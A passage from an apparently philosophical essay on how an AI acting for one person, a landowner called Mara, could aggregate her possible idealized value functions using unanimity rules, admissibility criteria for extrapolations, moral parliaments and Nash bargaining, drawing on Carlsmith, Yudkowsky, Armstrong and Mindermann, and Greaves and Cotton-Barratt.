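and no alternative dominates *x* on *D*(*s*). Let the smaller set contain u1 and u2, and let the larger one add the u3 that rates mixed use at −1. The AI could then try mixed use on a small plot for a year, which u1 and u2 both favor. Before converting the whole property permanently, it would have to consult u3 as well, and u3's objection would send the decision back to Mara.

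The nested sets require only that the idealizations be ranked by plausibility, so the designers need not decide whether u3 deserves a weight of 0.01 or 0.02. They also need a measure of the stakes, but Hill's 2012 paper takes the importance of a decision as given. For Mara, the AI could use the area affected and the cost of reversing the change, neither of which depends on a common scale for u1 and u2.

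A large project can still be divided into many small ones. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, describes someone who has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black. They might accept a small bet on black and prefer each slightly larger bet to the one before, but be undecided about the same bet multiplied by 100,000. If preference were fully transitive, they would have to accept the enormous bet, so Hill requires transitivity only where the person has a definite preference. An AI that converted Mara's land one small plot at a time could end up making a change that it would have referred to her if it had been proposed all at once. It therefore has to assess the stakes of the whole series before starting.

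Hill distinguishes two ways to choose when nobody can defer. A government that bases its climate policy only on established science relies on the beliefs it holds with enough confidence, however few. An entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling uses all their beliefs, including hunches. The entrepreneur's method is harder to justify for an AI acting for someone else, such as Mara, because she bears the consequences of a bad hunch.

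Of these intermediate rules, nested sets stay closest to acting only on agreement. When the stakes are highest, the AI acts only on options that every admissible function endorses. At lower stakes, it needs endorsement only from every function in a smaller, more plausible set, so it may overrule an implausible extrapolation of Mara without asking her. The level of stakes at which the larger set applies depends on how much risk of being misunderstood she is willing to accept, and she can decide that now, before anyone extrapolates her values.

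## Which idealizations belong in the set

At the highest stakes, any function in the admissible set can block an action, so the choice of functions matters a great deal. Designers can give a doubtful idealization a low weight instead of excluding it, but they still have to decide which ones get any weight.

### What the boundary controls

As we saw, enlarging the set can only remove endorsed options and add maximal ones. The combined rule requires both endorsement and maximality, so enlarging the set can either add or remove options that the rule permits.

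Two more extrapolations of Mara have the value functions *v* and *w*. Under *v*, she has come to dislike fences, so mixed use is worth −1, while cleaning the well is still worth 2. Under *w*, she has come to believe that people should leave land to itself, and the five options in their usual order are worth 0, −4, −6, −8 and −8.

| Admissible set | Pairs on which all functions agree | Endorsed over the default | Permitted by the combined rule |
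|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | Clean the well, Mixed use, Woodland | Woodland |
| u2 | 10 | Clean the well, Mixed use, Homes | Homes |
| u1, u2 | 3 | Clean the well, Mixed use | Mixed use |
| u1, u2, *v* | 1 | Clean the well | Clean the well |
| u1, u2, *w* | 0 | None | None |

Adding *v* makes the AI switch from mixed use to cleaning the well, which the combined rule had forbidden. Removing u2 allows the AI to plant the woodland. Excluding an idealization gives the AI more freedom to act, even though it may sound like a precaution.

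Designers only need to argue about adding a function if it would rule out something that all the existing members accept. They need not argue about weighted averages of existing members, for example, because adding these does not change the combined rule.

The extreme case is a set that contains both a function *u* and its negative, −*u*. Suppose *x* dominates *y*. Then *x* has the higher expected utility on *u*, and also on −*u*:

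$$EU_u(x)>EU_u(y)\quad\text{and}\quad -EU_u(x)>-EU_u(y).$$

The second inequality means that *x* has the lower expected utility on *u*, which contradicts the first. So no option dominates any other, whatever else the set contains. Every option is maximal and none is endorsed, so the AI always follows the default.

The function *w* has the same effect on Mara's five options, although it is not the negative of u1 or u2. Each option's values on u1, u2 and *w* add up to zero, so no option can have a higher value than another on all three. The Mara who would leave land to itself can therefore also stop the AI from acting, and she is harder to exclude than a Mara who wanted the opposite of everything Mara wants now, because she holds a recognizable view.

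### Why behavior does not settle the matter

Mara's conduct alone cannot show which functions belong in the set, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. To explain this behavior, π, the observer needs a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

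Any reward function can be part of an explanation that fits, because some planner will produce π from it. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out all the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is that the person's only aim is to do exactly what they do. A third is that they hate everything they do and choose the worst action at every step.

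Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose Mara cleans her well every spring. She may want clean water and act sensibly, or she may want foul water and reliably act against her own goals. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs. An AI that admitted every utility function compatible with her behavior would have both *u* and −*u* in its set, and would never do more than follow the default.

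The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values would have to specify how much such numbers influence that person, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

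They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

An AI with a model of Mara's mind would have more evidence than her behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. An observer who read her decision procedure could tell which, but only by knowing that a given variable represents her cards and not Bob's manner. Nobody has labeled the corresponding parts of a brain, so the observer would still have to make some assumptions.

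### Criteria for admission

The least controversial requirement is that an idealization correct factual mistakes. If a version of Mara wants the homes only because she thinks her relatives would move in, and they would not, that version's utility function does not belong in the set. Ideal-advisor theories base their accounts of a person's good on this idea. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Railton's wording allows for the two having different needs. A Mara who knew everything would have no use for a library on her land, but she might still want the actual Mara to have one.

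Full information would include knowing what each possible life is like. David Sobel objected in 1994 that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge, since experiencing one life can prevent someone from experiencing another as the person living it would. A Mara who has spent forty years alone in the woods and never known family life cannot also remember forty years among grandchildren. She could live the two lives in turn, forget each, and recover both memories at the end, but the order in which the memories returned might affect which life she preferred. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that understanding a life from the inside requires the traits and outlook of the person who lives it, so there may be no single point of view from which to compare them all. If these objections are right, the AI can consult only several partly informed versions of Mara, and requiring full information may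 widen the set, although it seemed likely to narrow it.

Even a version of a person with a vastly larger mind might be a poor guide to that person's values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of tiny machines computing something he has no concept of, and it tells him that preferring a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

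One response is to admit only extrapolations that stay close to the present person. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the result, medium if they would need extended education and argument first, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. But requiring closeness can protect prejudice. He points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A rule that excluded whatever shocks the present person would have excluded the moral progress of accepting it. It seems better to ask whether Mara could follow the steps that lead to an extrapolation than whether she likes the result.

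Closeness is also hard to measure. Suppose one extrapolation keeps nine of Mara's ten main concerns but drops the strongest, her attachment to her family, while another keeps that attachment and drops four minor concerns. The first is closer if we count concerns, but the second may be closer if we weight them by strength.

Mara could decide for herself which procedures are acceptable. Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves this decision to the present person, and his procedure would check whether Fred wants a desire included before determining what his volition recommends. This doesn't help if Mara has no view, and Carlsmith raises two further difficulties. First, a wish about one's wishes is still only a wish, so it is unclear why Mara's wish to care less about her family should override the care itself. Second, if her approval is final, she can never be wrong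 about the procedure. Yet if she approved of solitary reading and then learned that it would leave her indifferent to her relatives, she might reasonably decide that the reading was a bad idea. She should therefore be able to revise her approval, and the AI should tell her that removing a procedure may permit an action that the procedure would have blocked.

An admissible extrapolation must also be free of manipulation. Carlsmith considers a test that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The test would flag a speaker who could convince anyone of anything, but it would also flag many ordinary attachments, since most people would love a different hometown if they had grown up there. It also misses some troubling cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about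 the book may consider it brainwashing, while its readers think it gave them insight.

Armstrong and Mindermann formally define an AI as overriding someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behavior serves that function badly. An AI that pressured Mara into signing for the homes would have overridden her if she really wanted the woodland. But we need to know what she wanted before we can apply the definition. Her signature would make equal sense if the pressure had changed her values and she had then acted rationally on the new ones. The definition also has no natural baseline, so an AI that merely failed to make Mara perfectly rational would count as overriding her. We therefore cannot use it to find her values, although it might help protect values we had already identified.

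Designers might instead require stability, admitting only extrapolations that further reflection would leave unchanged. This would exclude a version of Mara who wants the woodland because she read a moving essay the day before. But it would also admit someone who has stopped listening to arguments or who avoids learning unwelcome facts, and it could exclude a thoughtful person who keeps changing her mind for good reasons. A better test would check whether each extrapolation survives its strongest critics, but someone would have to choose the critics and decide how long they may speak. Stability also fails to single out one extrapolation when reflection can end in several places.

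### How choosing a procedure expresses values

Carlsmith traces these difficulties to a common source. He contrasts people with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a known place in its code, so its designers could give it more knowledge and then check that the goal was still the same. People's values are not written in any such place. On the view he is examining, a person's true values are whatever the right idealization would produce, so nobody can identify the right idealization by checking whether it preserved those values.

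Carlsmith then considers three ways to specify the procedure. The first does so without appealing to what the person thinks. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But it does not resolve a conflict between two things the person values for their own sake. A designer might also require the person to reflect calmly, with vivid imagination and plenty of empathy. Each requirement favors some values over others, and the facts do not establish why it is better to judge when calm than when agitated. The choice between reflecting alone and reflecting with family raises the same problem.

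The second way relies on the person's present attitudes, which may conflict or be mistaken. The third relies on their idealized attitudes, but finding those already requires an idealization procedure. It is also hard to know how far to idealize. If someone proposes that ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, we can ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They must create themselves, often now. They may still consult their hypothetical selves and decide how much authority to give each one. Mara could learn what both kinds of reflection would lead her to want and then commit to the woodland, without supposing that she had discovered an answer that already existed.

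Some boundaries are not arbitrary even if the argument holds. If Mara wants homes for relatives who would never live in them, she is mistaken by her own present standards, and Carlsmith accepts that there are mistakes of this kind. But the argument does imply that designers who choose between solitary and family reflection are making part of Mara's choice for her. Requiring both kinds of reflection to endorse an option reduces the designers' influence, since neither kind alone can settle how the land is used. They are still not neutral, because a wide set of idealizations favors whatever default they chose. When Mara can make the choice herself, the AI should tell her what depends on it and wait for her to decide.

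### Letting the extrapolated person choose

Defining wisdom by asking what definition a wiser self would choose is circular, but perhaps this is less of a problem than it looks. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. But a person can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask what definition that slightly wiser self would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing. Each step is well defined because the process starts from the present self.

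Let *C*(*P*) be the procedure Mara would choose after undergoing procedure *P*. The process settles when it reaches a fixed point, where

$$C(P)=P.$$

More than one idealization may endorse itself, as Yudkowsky accepts. Suppose Mara would choose solitary reflection after reflecting alone, and family reflection after reflecting with her family. If the AI starts by imagining her after a quiet afternoon with a book, it may end at solitary reflection, but if it starts by imagining her after Sunday lunch with her relatives, it may end at family reflection. No step is circular, but the result depends on which starting point the designers happened to pick.

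Being a fixed point is also a weak recommendation. As Carlsmith notes, someone who brainwashed a person into valuing only paperclips could probably make them grateful for it too. A procedure does seem suspect if it leads Mara to reject it, but excluding every such procedure might leave the AI's set empty. After a year alone she might wish she had consulted her family, and after a year with them she might wish she had thought for herself. With no functions in the set, it would be trivially true that every function in it ranked every option above the default. An AI that tested only for endorsement would then be free to do anything, so its designers must treat an empty set as a failure.

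### Accepting a vague boundary

The other reply is that a boundary can be useful without being sharp. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. If reasonable designers would draw the boundary in different places, the AI could act only on options that pass under all of those boundaries.

Let *U*₁, …, *U*ₘ be the sets that result from the different boundaries. An option *x* is endorsed over the default *d* on all of them exactly when

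$$EU_u(x)>EU_u(d)\quad\text{for every }u\in U_1\cup\dots\cup U_m.$$

Requiring an option to be endorsed under every designer's set is therefore the same as combining the sets into one. This protects Mara from a designer who leaves out an inconvenient idealization, but it also lets the most inclusive designer decide which functions can block an action.

If designers disagree about which functions to admit, an AI's choice can depend on whether it requires their sets to permit the same option or pools the functions before applying the combined rule. Suppose one designer would admit only u1 and another only u2. Under the combined rule, the first set permits only the woodland and the second only the homes, so an AI that required agreement on the final choice would leave the land alone. But both functions rank mixed use above the default, and the combined rule permits it when applied to u1 and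 u2 together, so an AI that pooled the functions first would choose mixed use. Pooling fits the original policy better, since both Maras prefer mixed use to doing nothing.

The phrase "reasonable designers" is vague as well. If a year of reflection is acceptable, a year and a day presumably is too, and enough such steps could take us to the mind the size of a galaxy. But the vagueness affects the AI's decision only if some borderline extrapolation disagrees with the rest. Carlsmith expects few of his possible idealized selves to devote themselves to maximizing helium or eating bricks, even if there is no fact about which of them is the right one. If the only objection to cleaning the well comes from *w*, the AI can ask Mara whether she minds people interfering with the land at all. She may be able to answer that today, and the AI does not need a theory of which idealizations are acceptable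 to ask her.

### Redrawing the boundary until it gives an answer

Arbital advises suspecting the method if the extrapolations don't cohere anywhere, but it also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes. The definition that finally passed would probably still have flaws that nobody had noticed.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose every definition the designers try is defective, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking acceptable anyway. After three tries, the probability that at least one has passed is

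$$1-0.95^3\approx0.14.$$

After twelve tries it is about 46 per cent.

If the first definition failed, Yudkowsky would let programmers try perhaps three in all, which would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Searching through many acceptable solutions for one that suited the programmer would be gerrymandering. He would also let the AI itself try more than one plausible definition of what people want, provided that it looks only for coherence, searches a small space, accepts the first adequate result and does not force agreement where none exists. A final human judge would then check that the answer made sense. If the search failed, the AI should conclude that people want nothing coherent in this sense, and stop.

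These conditions need to be stronger when we are choosing which of one person's idealizations to admit. Yudkowsky was describing different ways to extrapolate the same population, so a new definition did not gain coherence by leaving people out. With Mara, the easiest way to increase agreement is to delete the functions that conflict with the others. A set containing only u1 or only u2 is perfectly coherent, so designers who looked only for coherence could justify either the woodland or the homes.

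Designers would be safer fixing the criteria before they compute what any idealized version of a person would want, but they shouldn't ignore the results completely. If a procedure produced a Mara who wanted to poison her neighbors' water, that would be good evidence that the procedure had gone wrong. A surprising result is a reason to examine the procedure, but designers should exclude the procedure only for a defect that would have counted against it if they had liked the result. If they exclude the family conversations because one cousin did most of the talking, they must also exclude the solitary reading if one author wrote most of the books.

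## Bargaining and parliaments among one person's extrapolations

Even with a fixed admissible set, unanimity doesn't allow trades. Each extrapolated Mara can block a plan, but none can give up something she hardly cares about in return for something she badly wants, as negotiators do. We could instead imagine that each extrapolation sends a delegate to a meeting, and have the AI do whatever the delegates would agree on.

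### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Suppose someone gives a probability of 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The utilitarian delegates might give way on nearly everything in exchange for one thing they consider extremely important. The person would then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

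Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to make this deal. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe the parliament chooses at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of a hundred are then worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person doesn't have to act at random.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call this rule proportional chances voting and apply it to Kira's choice of dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie. Thirty care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams, ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and twenty object only to pork. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it, although only ten insist on it.

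If the delegates represent idealizations of Mara, their numbers no longer have to reflect probabilities, because there may be no single correct idealization. The delegates also all represent the same person. When u2 loses a vote, only Mara's values are at stake, and she also gains whatever u1 gains, whereas animals may suffer when one of Kira's moral theories loses.

### The Nash solution

A parliament is hard to apply because it leaves open which bargain the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by dropping the voting and using the mathematical theory of bargaining. Each party has a utility function, and there is a disagreement point, *d*, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, considers only options that leave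 no party worse off than *d*. It selects the one with the largest product of gains:

$$N(a)=\prod_i\bigl[EU_{u_i}(a)-EU_{u_i}(d)\bigr]^{w_i}.$$

The exponents *w*ᵢ are the parties' weights, and we can leave them out if they are equal. Let *d* be the option of leaving Mara's land alone, worth (0, 0).

| Option | Gain on u1 | Gain on u2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the well | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed use | 3 | 3 | 9 |
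| Woodland | 10 | −2 | Not eligible |
| Homes for relatives | −2 | 10 | Not eligible |
| Fair lottery between woodland and homes | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The Nash solution is the lottery if the AI may use one, and mixed use if it may not.

The Nash solution doesn't require a common scale. Multiplying u1 by 10 multiplies every product by 10, and moving its zero moves the disagreement point by the same amount, so gains are unchanged. When we rescaled u1, the maximin choice switched from mixed use to the lodge for visiting relatives, originally worth (1, 6). Mixed use has the higher Nash product both before the change, by 9 to 6, and after it, by 90 to 60.

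Nash showed that only his solution satisfies four conditions, which *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) sets out. Rescaling a party's utilities must not change the outcome. No available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the last condition. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have received, and it again selects the fair lottery for Mara's land.

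If the disagreement point is the AI's default, any option with a positive product is better than the default on every function, and no option dominates the one with the largest product. The Nash solution is therefore always one of the options that the combined rule of maximality and endorsement permits, and it adds a way to choose among them. The combined rule permits both mixed use and a plan worth (3.1, 0.1), but the Nash solution excludes that plan because its product is only 0.31.

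Outliers with enormous stakes also have little effect on the Nash lottery. The implausible function that assigns 10,000 to the woodland and 0 to everything else dominated the weighted sum with a weight of only 0.01. With the same weight here, and weights of 0.495 each for u1 and u2, that function raises the woodland's chance from 50 to about 50.2 per cent. Replacing the 10,000 with 10 million would not raise the chance any further.

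The lottery is still an awkward result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is dividing a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare and doesn't know how to compare them. Many people in his position want to split the money. The Nash solution can justify a split even if every dollar does as much good as the last, whereas maximizing a weighted sum would normally put the whole budget into one cause. But the Nash solution equally justifies a suitably weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause or the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy to toss the coin.

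On Mara's land, an AI that bargains would choose the coin toss, although either result is worse than leaving the land alone on one of the functions. Arbital recommends tossing a coin when two people want different juices and only one kind is available, but there the loser is lukewarm about the other juice and would not rather go without. An AI that bargains therefore needs the same limit as the combined rule on the chance of ending below the default. With that limit, it would choose mixed use.

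### What happens if the delegates cannot agree

Unlike real negotiators, who know roughly what will happen if talks fail, imaginary delegates need the designers to choose a disagreement point for them. That choice can determine the outcome of the bargaining.

| Fallback | Disagreement point | Product for mixed use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the land alone | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Each function gets its worst available value | (−2, −2) | 25 |
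| A fair coin decides which delegate rules | (4, 4) | Not eligible |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider all three kinds of fallback. With the second, an irrelevant suggestion can change the result. If someone proposes paving the land, worth (−50, −2), the worst value on u1 falls to −50. Mixed use then has a product of 53 × 5 = 265 and the homes have 48 × 12 = 576, so the homes win because of a plan that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that we can avoid this by ignoring dominated options when we look for the worst values.

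The third fallback, random dictator, picks one extrapolation by chance and lets it decide. If each has a half chance of being picked, both delegates expect 4, so neither will accept mixed use at 3. Delegates will accept a compromise only if it beats what they expect from the lottery, and some compromises do. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone can save all of one group and lose the other, or do nothing and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On a view that values all the animals equally, a coin toss between the shafts is worth 15 and doing nothing is worth 18. On a view that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, the figures are 7.5 and 9. Delegates for both views would therefore agree to do nothing. Similarly, both delegates would accept mixed use if a better design raised its value to 5 for each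 of them.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the lottery only for indivisible choices. To divide a resource, their "moral marketplace" gives each theory's delegate a share in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the result of each delegate spending their share as they prefer. Suppose Jane is torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If half her savings go to a fertility program and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 under both theories. Giving everything to malaria prevention is worth 3 under both, so the delegates agree on that.

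We could also give each of Mara's delegates half of the land. One would plant trees on her half and the other would build homes on hers. The woodland would be noisy and the homes would be in shade, so suppose the result is worth only (2.5, 2.5). If lotteries are not allowed, both delegates would now accept mixed use at (3, 3), because it plans the two halves together. They refuse mixed use if the fallback is a coin toss but accept it if the fallback is a divided property. Mara's values are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the fallback has a lot of influence over the outcome.

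### Cederborg's objection

The parliamentary model became part of the proposal to extrapolate the values of all humankind, and there the random-dictator fallback turned out to have a serious flaw. Thomas Cederborg noticed that it gives a great deal of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everybody else, the random-dictator fallback is then worth at most

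$$0.99\times1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01,$$

which is worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could demand that all resources be used their way in return for doing no harm. They would not be bluffing, since they really do want the hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

The objection requires only that one extrapolation's favorite option happens to be terrible on the others' functions. It doesn't require malice, and it seems unlikely that any extrapolation of Mara would want to torment the others, since they share her memories and most of her attachments. If a procedure did produce a cruel extrapolation, the designers could ask what had gone wrong with the procedure.

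Suppose a third Mara, with a weight of 0.01, has concluded that attachment to any place is a weakness. She would most like the land to become a quarry, which is worth 10 to her and −500 on both u1 and u2. A small gravel pit is worth 5 to her and −1 on u1 and u2, and everything else is worth 0 to her. If u1 and u2 have equal shares of the remaining weight, the fallback is worth

$$0.495\times10+0.495\times(-2)+0.01\times(-500)=-1.04$$

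on each of them. The gravel pit now counts as an improvement for everyone, although both of the original Maras would rather leave the land alone. The weighted Nash solution limits the damage by giving the pit only about a 3 per cent chance. But if the quarry were worth −50,000 on u1 and u2, it would select the pit outright. This fits a general result in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, that a very implausible theory can get its way if disagreement would be far worse for the others than for it.

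If the fallback is leaving the land alone, the third Mara has much less power. She can block plans that do nothing for her, and she might get a small chance of a gravel pit in exchange for agreeing. But no bargain can give u1 or u2 a lower expected utility than leaving the land alone would.

Cederborg's remedy, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is to give each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. This works less well for a single person, because all the extrapolations have preferences about the same Mara. The nearest equivalent would be to let the present Mara reject an extrapolation's preference about her life, such as the wish to cure her of her attachments.

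### Packages of choices

Bargaining can find improvements that an AI would miss if it took each decision separately. Suppose a row of oaks along the boundary is worth (5, −1) to two delegates, because it shades the family's vegetable garden, and a guest cottage by the road is worth (−1, 5). Neither proposal would get unanimous support on its own. If the values are additive, doing both is worth (4, 4), so the delegates would agree to do both.

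But we don't need delegates to see this. The AI could list the four possible policies (neither, only the oaks, only the cottage, or both) and apply dominance to the list. Each function ranks doing both above doing neither, so both functions endorse the package over the default. The advantage comes from judging whole policies instead of single choices.

Bargaining is still useful once the AI considers whole policies, because someone could attach an unpopular rider to a popular plan. If mixed use is worth (3, 3) and the rider is worth (1, −2), the package is worth (4, 1), which still beats the default on both functions. Mixed use alone doesn't dominate the package, so the combined rule permits either. The Nash solution is mixed use without the rider, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 1.

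The AI also has to be able to carry out the whole package. If it plants the oaks first and the cottage then gets planning permission only with probability *r*, the policy is worth 5 − *r* on u1 and 5*r* − 1 on u2. It beats the default on both functions only if *r* is above 20 per cent, and even then the family may end up with a shaded garden and no cottage.

Every version of the approach has trouble settling how many choices to package together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also decide whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, on which the choice about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing does. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for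 each. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is almost ideal on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a defect, since any limit on the size of the package short of a person's whole life seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament. If it meets for each small decision, it can produce a series of choices that every delegate thinks worse than another available series. If it meets only once, to plan a whole life, it would be impossibly hard to consult.

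Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should. An AI can decide on much larger plans than Jenny can, but it is naturally limited to what Mara asked it to manage. It may trade oaks against a cottage, but it should not use Mara's pension to compensate u2 for the woodland.

### Whether delegates deserve a fair deal

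Among people, we want balanced gains partly because each person has a claim to fair treatment. Mara's delegates are fictions, so nobody is wronged if u2 gains less than u1. Balance can also reduce expected value. Suppose one plan is worth (9, 1) and another (4, 4). If u1 and u2 are equally likely to be correct and share a common scale, the first plan has an expected value of 5 for Mara and the second has 4. The Nash solution still selects the second because its product is 16, compared with 9 for the first. In effect, the Nash solution maximizes the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so it gives up expected value to avoid a small gain for any function.

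A defender can answer that the fairness is owed to Mara. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that someone unsure which moral theory is right should look for a good compromise rather than the best gamble, and the case for this seems stronger when an AI is acting on another person's behalf. If nothing makes either function correct, compromising loses no expected value, and a plan that gives nearly everything to u1 requires the AI to make a choice between the two that it had no authority to make. So I think the objection succeeds if the spread is uncertainty with known probabilities and a common scale, and is much weaker otherwise.

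Even for moral theories, it is unsettled whether bargaining is better than maximizing a weighted sum. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing a weighted sum, but when they published the paper as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called the question open.

Delegates who bargain might also lie or make threats. Newberry and Ord avoid some of these problems by stipulating what the delegates know, which they can do because the delegates are imaginary. Mara's AI has a simpler protection against lying, since it computes each utility function before bargaining begins and doesn't rely on delegates to report their preferences. If the designers also fix the default in advance, the only threat a delegate can make is to refuse, which is the same veto that makes the default hard to change under unanimity.

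Pretending that the delegates face a lottery also causes a problem. Suppose u1 has 60 delegates, u2 has 40, and mixed use is worth (5, 5). The random-dictator fallback is worth (5.2, 2.8), so u1's delegates won't accept mixed use by itself. They might accept a 90 per cent chance of mixed use and a 10 per cent chance of the woodland, worth (5.5, 4.3). But the AI carries out the option with the most votes, which is mixed use, so u1's delegates get 5 when they could have had 5.2 by refusing. We therefore cannot defend the result as one the delegates would have agreed to, although it doesn't wrong them, since they are imaginary.

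### Counting near-duplicates

Double counting distorts the Nash solution much as it distorts a weighted sum. If the designers list two kinds of family conversation that both produce u2 and give all three functions equal exponents, the gain in u2 is twice the gain in u1, and the chance of woodland in the lottery falls from 50 to about 39 per cent.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted version prevents this if the copies divide the original weight between them, because

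$$x^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=x^{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The designers cannot use the formula to decide whether the two kinds of conversation should share one weight, and the decision is harder when the results are similar but not identical.

In a parliament, near-duplicates can have the opposite effect. Newberry and Ord say that how we divide delegates into theories doesn't matter, since each delegate votes individually. This is right as long as similar delegates vote for the same option. Suppose 40 delegates want the woodland and 60 want homes, but the 60 are split equally among three slightly different sites. The woodland wins by 40 votes to 20, 20 and 20. The delegates for the homes would have united behind one site if they had known that the option with the most votes wins, but they had little reason to, because they believed that each option's chance of winning was proportional to its votes.

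Unanimity avoids both problems. A second copy of u2 changes nothing, however the designers count it. A near-copy matters only if it ranks some pair of plans differently from u2, for example because that version of Mara likes the homes but can't stand the shared driveway that mixed use would need.

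## Choosing among permitted options, once and over time

Requiring unanimity can still leave Mara's AI with more than one option. Mixed use, worth (3, 3), and the lodge for visiting relatives, worth (1, 6), each beat leaving the land alone on both functions, and neither dominates the other. The combined rule of maximality and endorsement permits either, but the AI can carry out only one.

### Choosing once

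One approach is to apply several tests in order. Levi requires a rational agent to choose an E-admissible option, but holds that expected utility does not determine which one. Other considerations may then decide. In his earlier work, the main one is security, which favors the E-admissible option with the best worst case.

The order of the tests matters because the safest option may fail the first one, as in Troffaes's example. Mixed use is the most secure of Mara's five original options, but it is not E-admissible. With it ruled out, the woodland and the homes tie on security at −2.

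An AI that applied the combined rule first and security second would choose mixed use over the lodge, because the worst value for mixed use is 3 and the worst for the lodge is 1. But this comparison needs a common scale for u1 and u2, and we saw that multiplying u1 by 10 reverses it.

Without a common scale, the AI could pick at random. This is easier to defend after the AI has applied the combined rule, because both Maras prefer either result to leaving the land alone. The designers should still choose the method before they see the options. If the AI always took the first option on the list, whoever wrote the list would have an advantage.

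Asking Mara is usually better than picking for her, because she can commit herself to one use of her land in a way the AI cannot. But she may be unreachable, or the decision may be too small to be worth her time.

### When waiting pays

The AI could also prefer options that keep later choices open. Suppose a survey, due in a year, has a 50 per cent chance of finding enough groundwater for an orchard with a few cottages, worth (8, 4). Starting mixed use now would rule out the orchard. Waiting leaves the land idle for a year, at a cost of *c* on each function. If the survey finds water, the AI will choose the orchard, which dominates mixed use. Otherwise it will go ahead with mixed use. Waiting is therefore worth

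$$0.5\times8+0.5\times3-c=5.5-c\quad\text{on } u_1,$$

$$0.5\times4+0.5\times3-c=3.5-c\quad\text{on } u_2.$$

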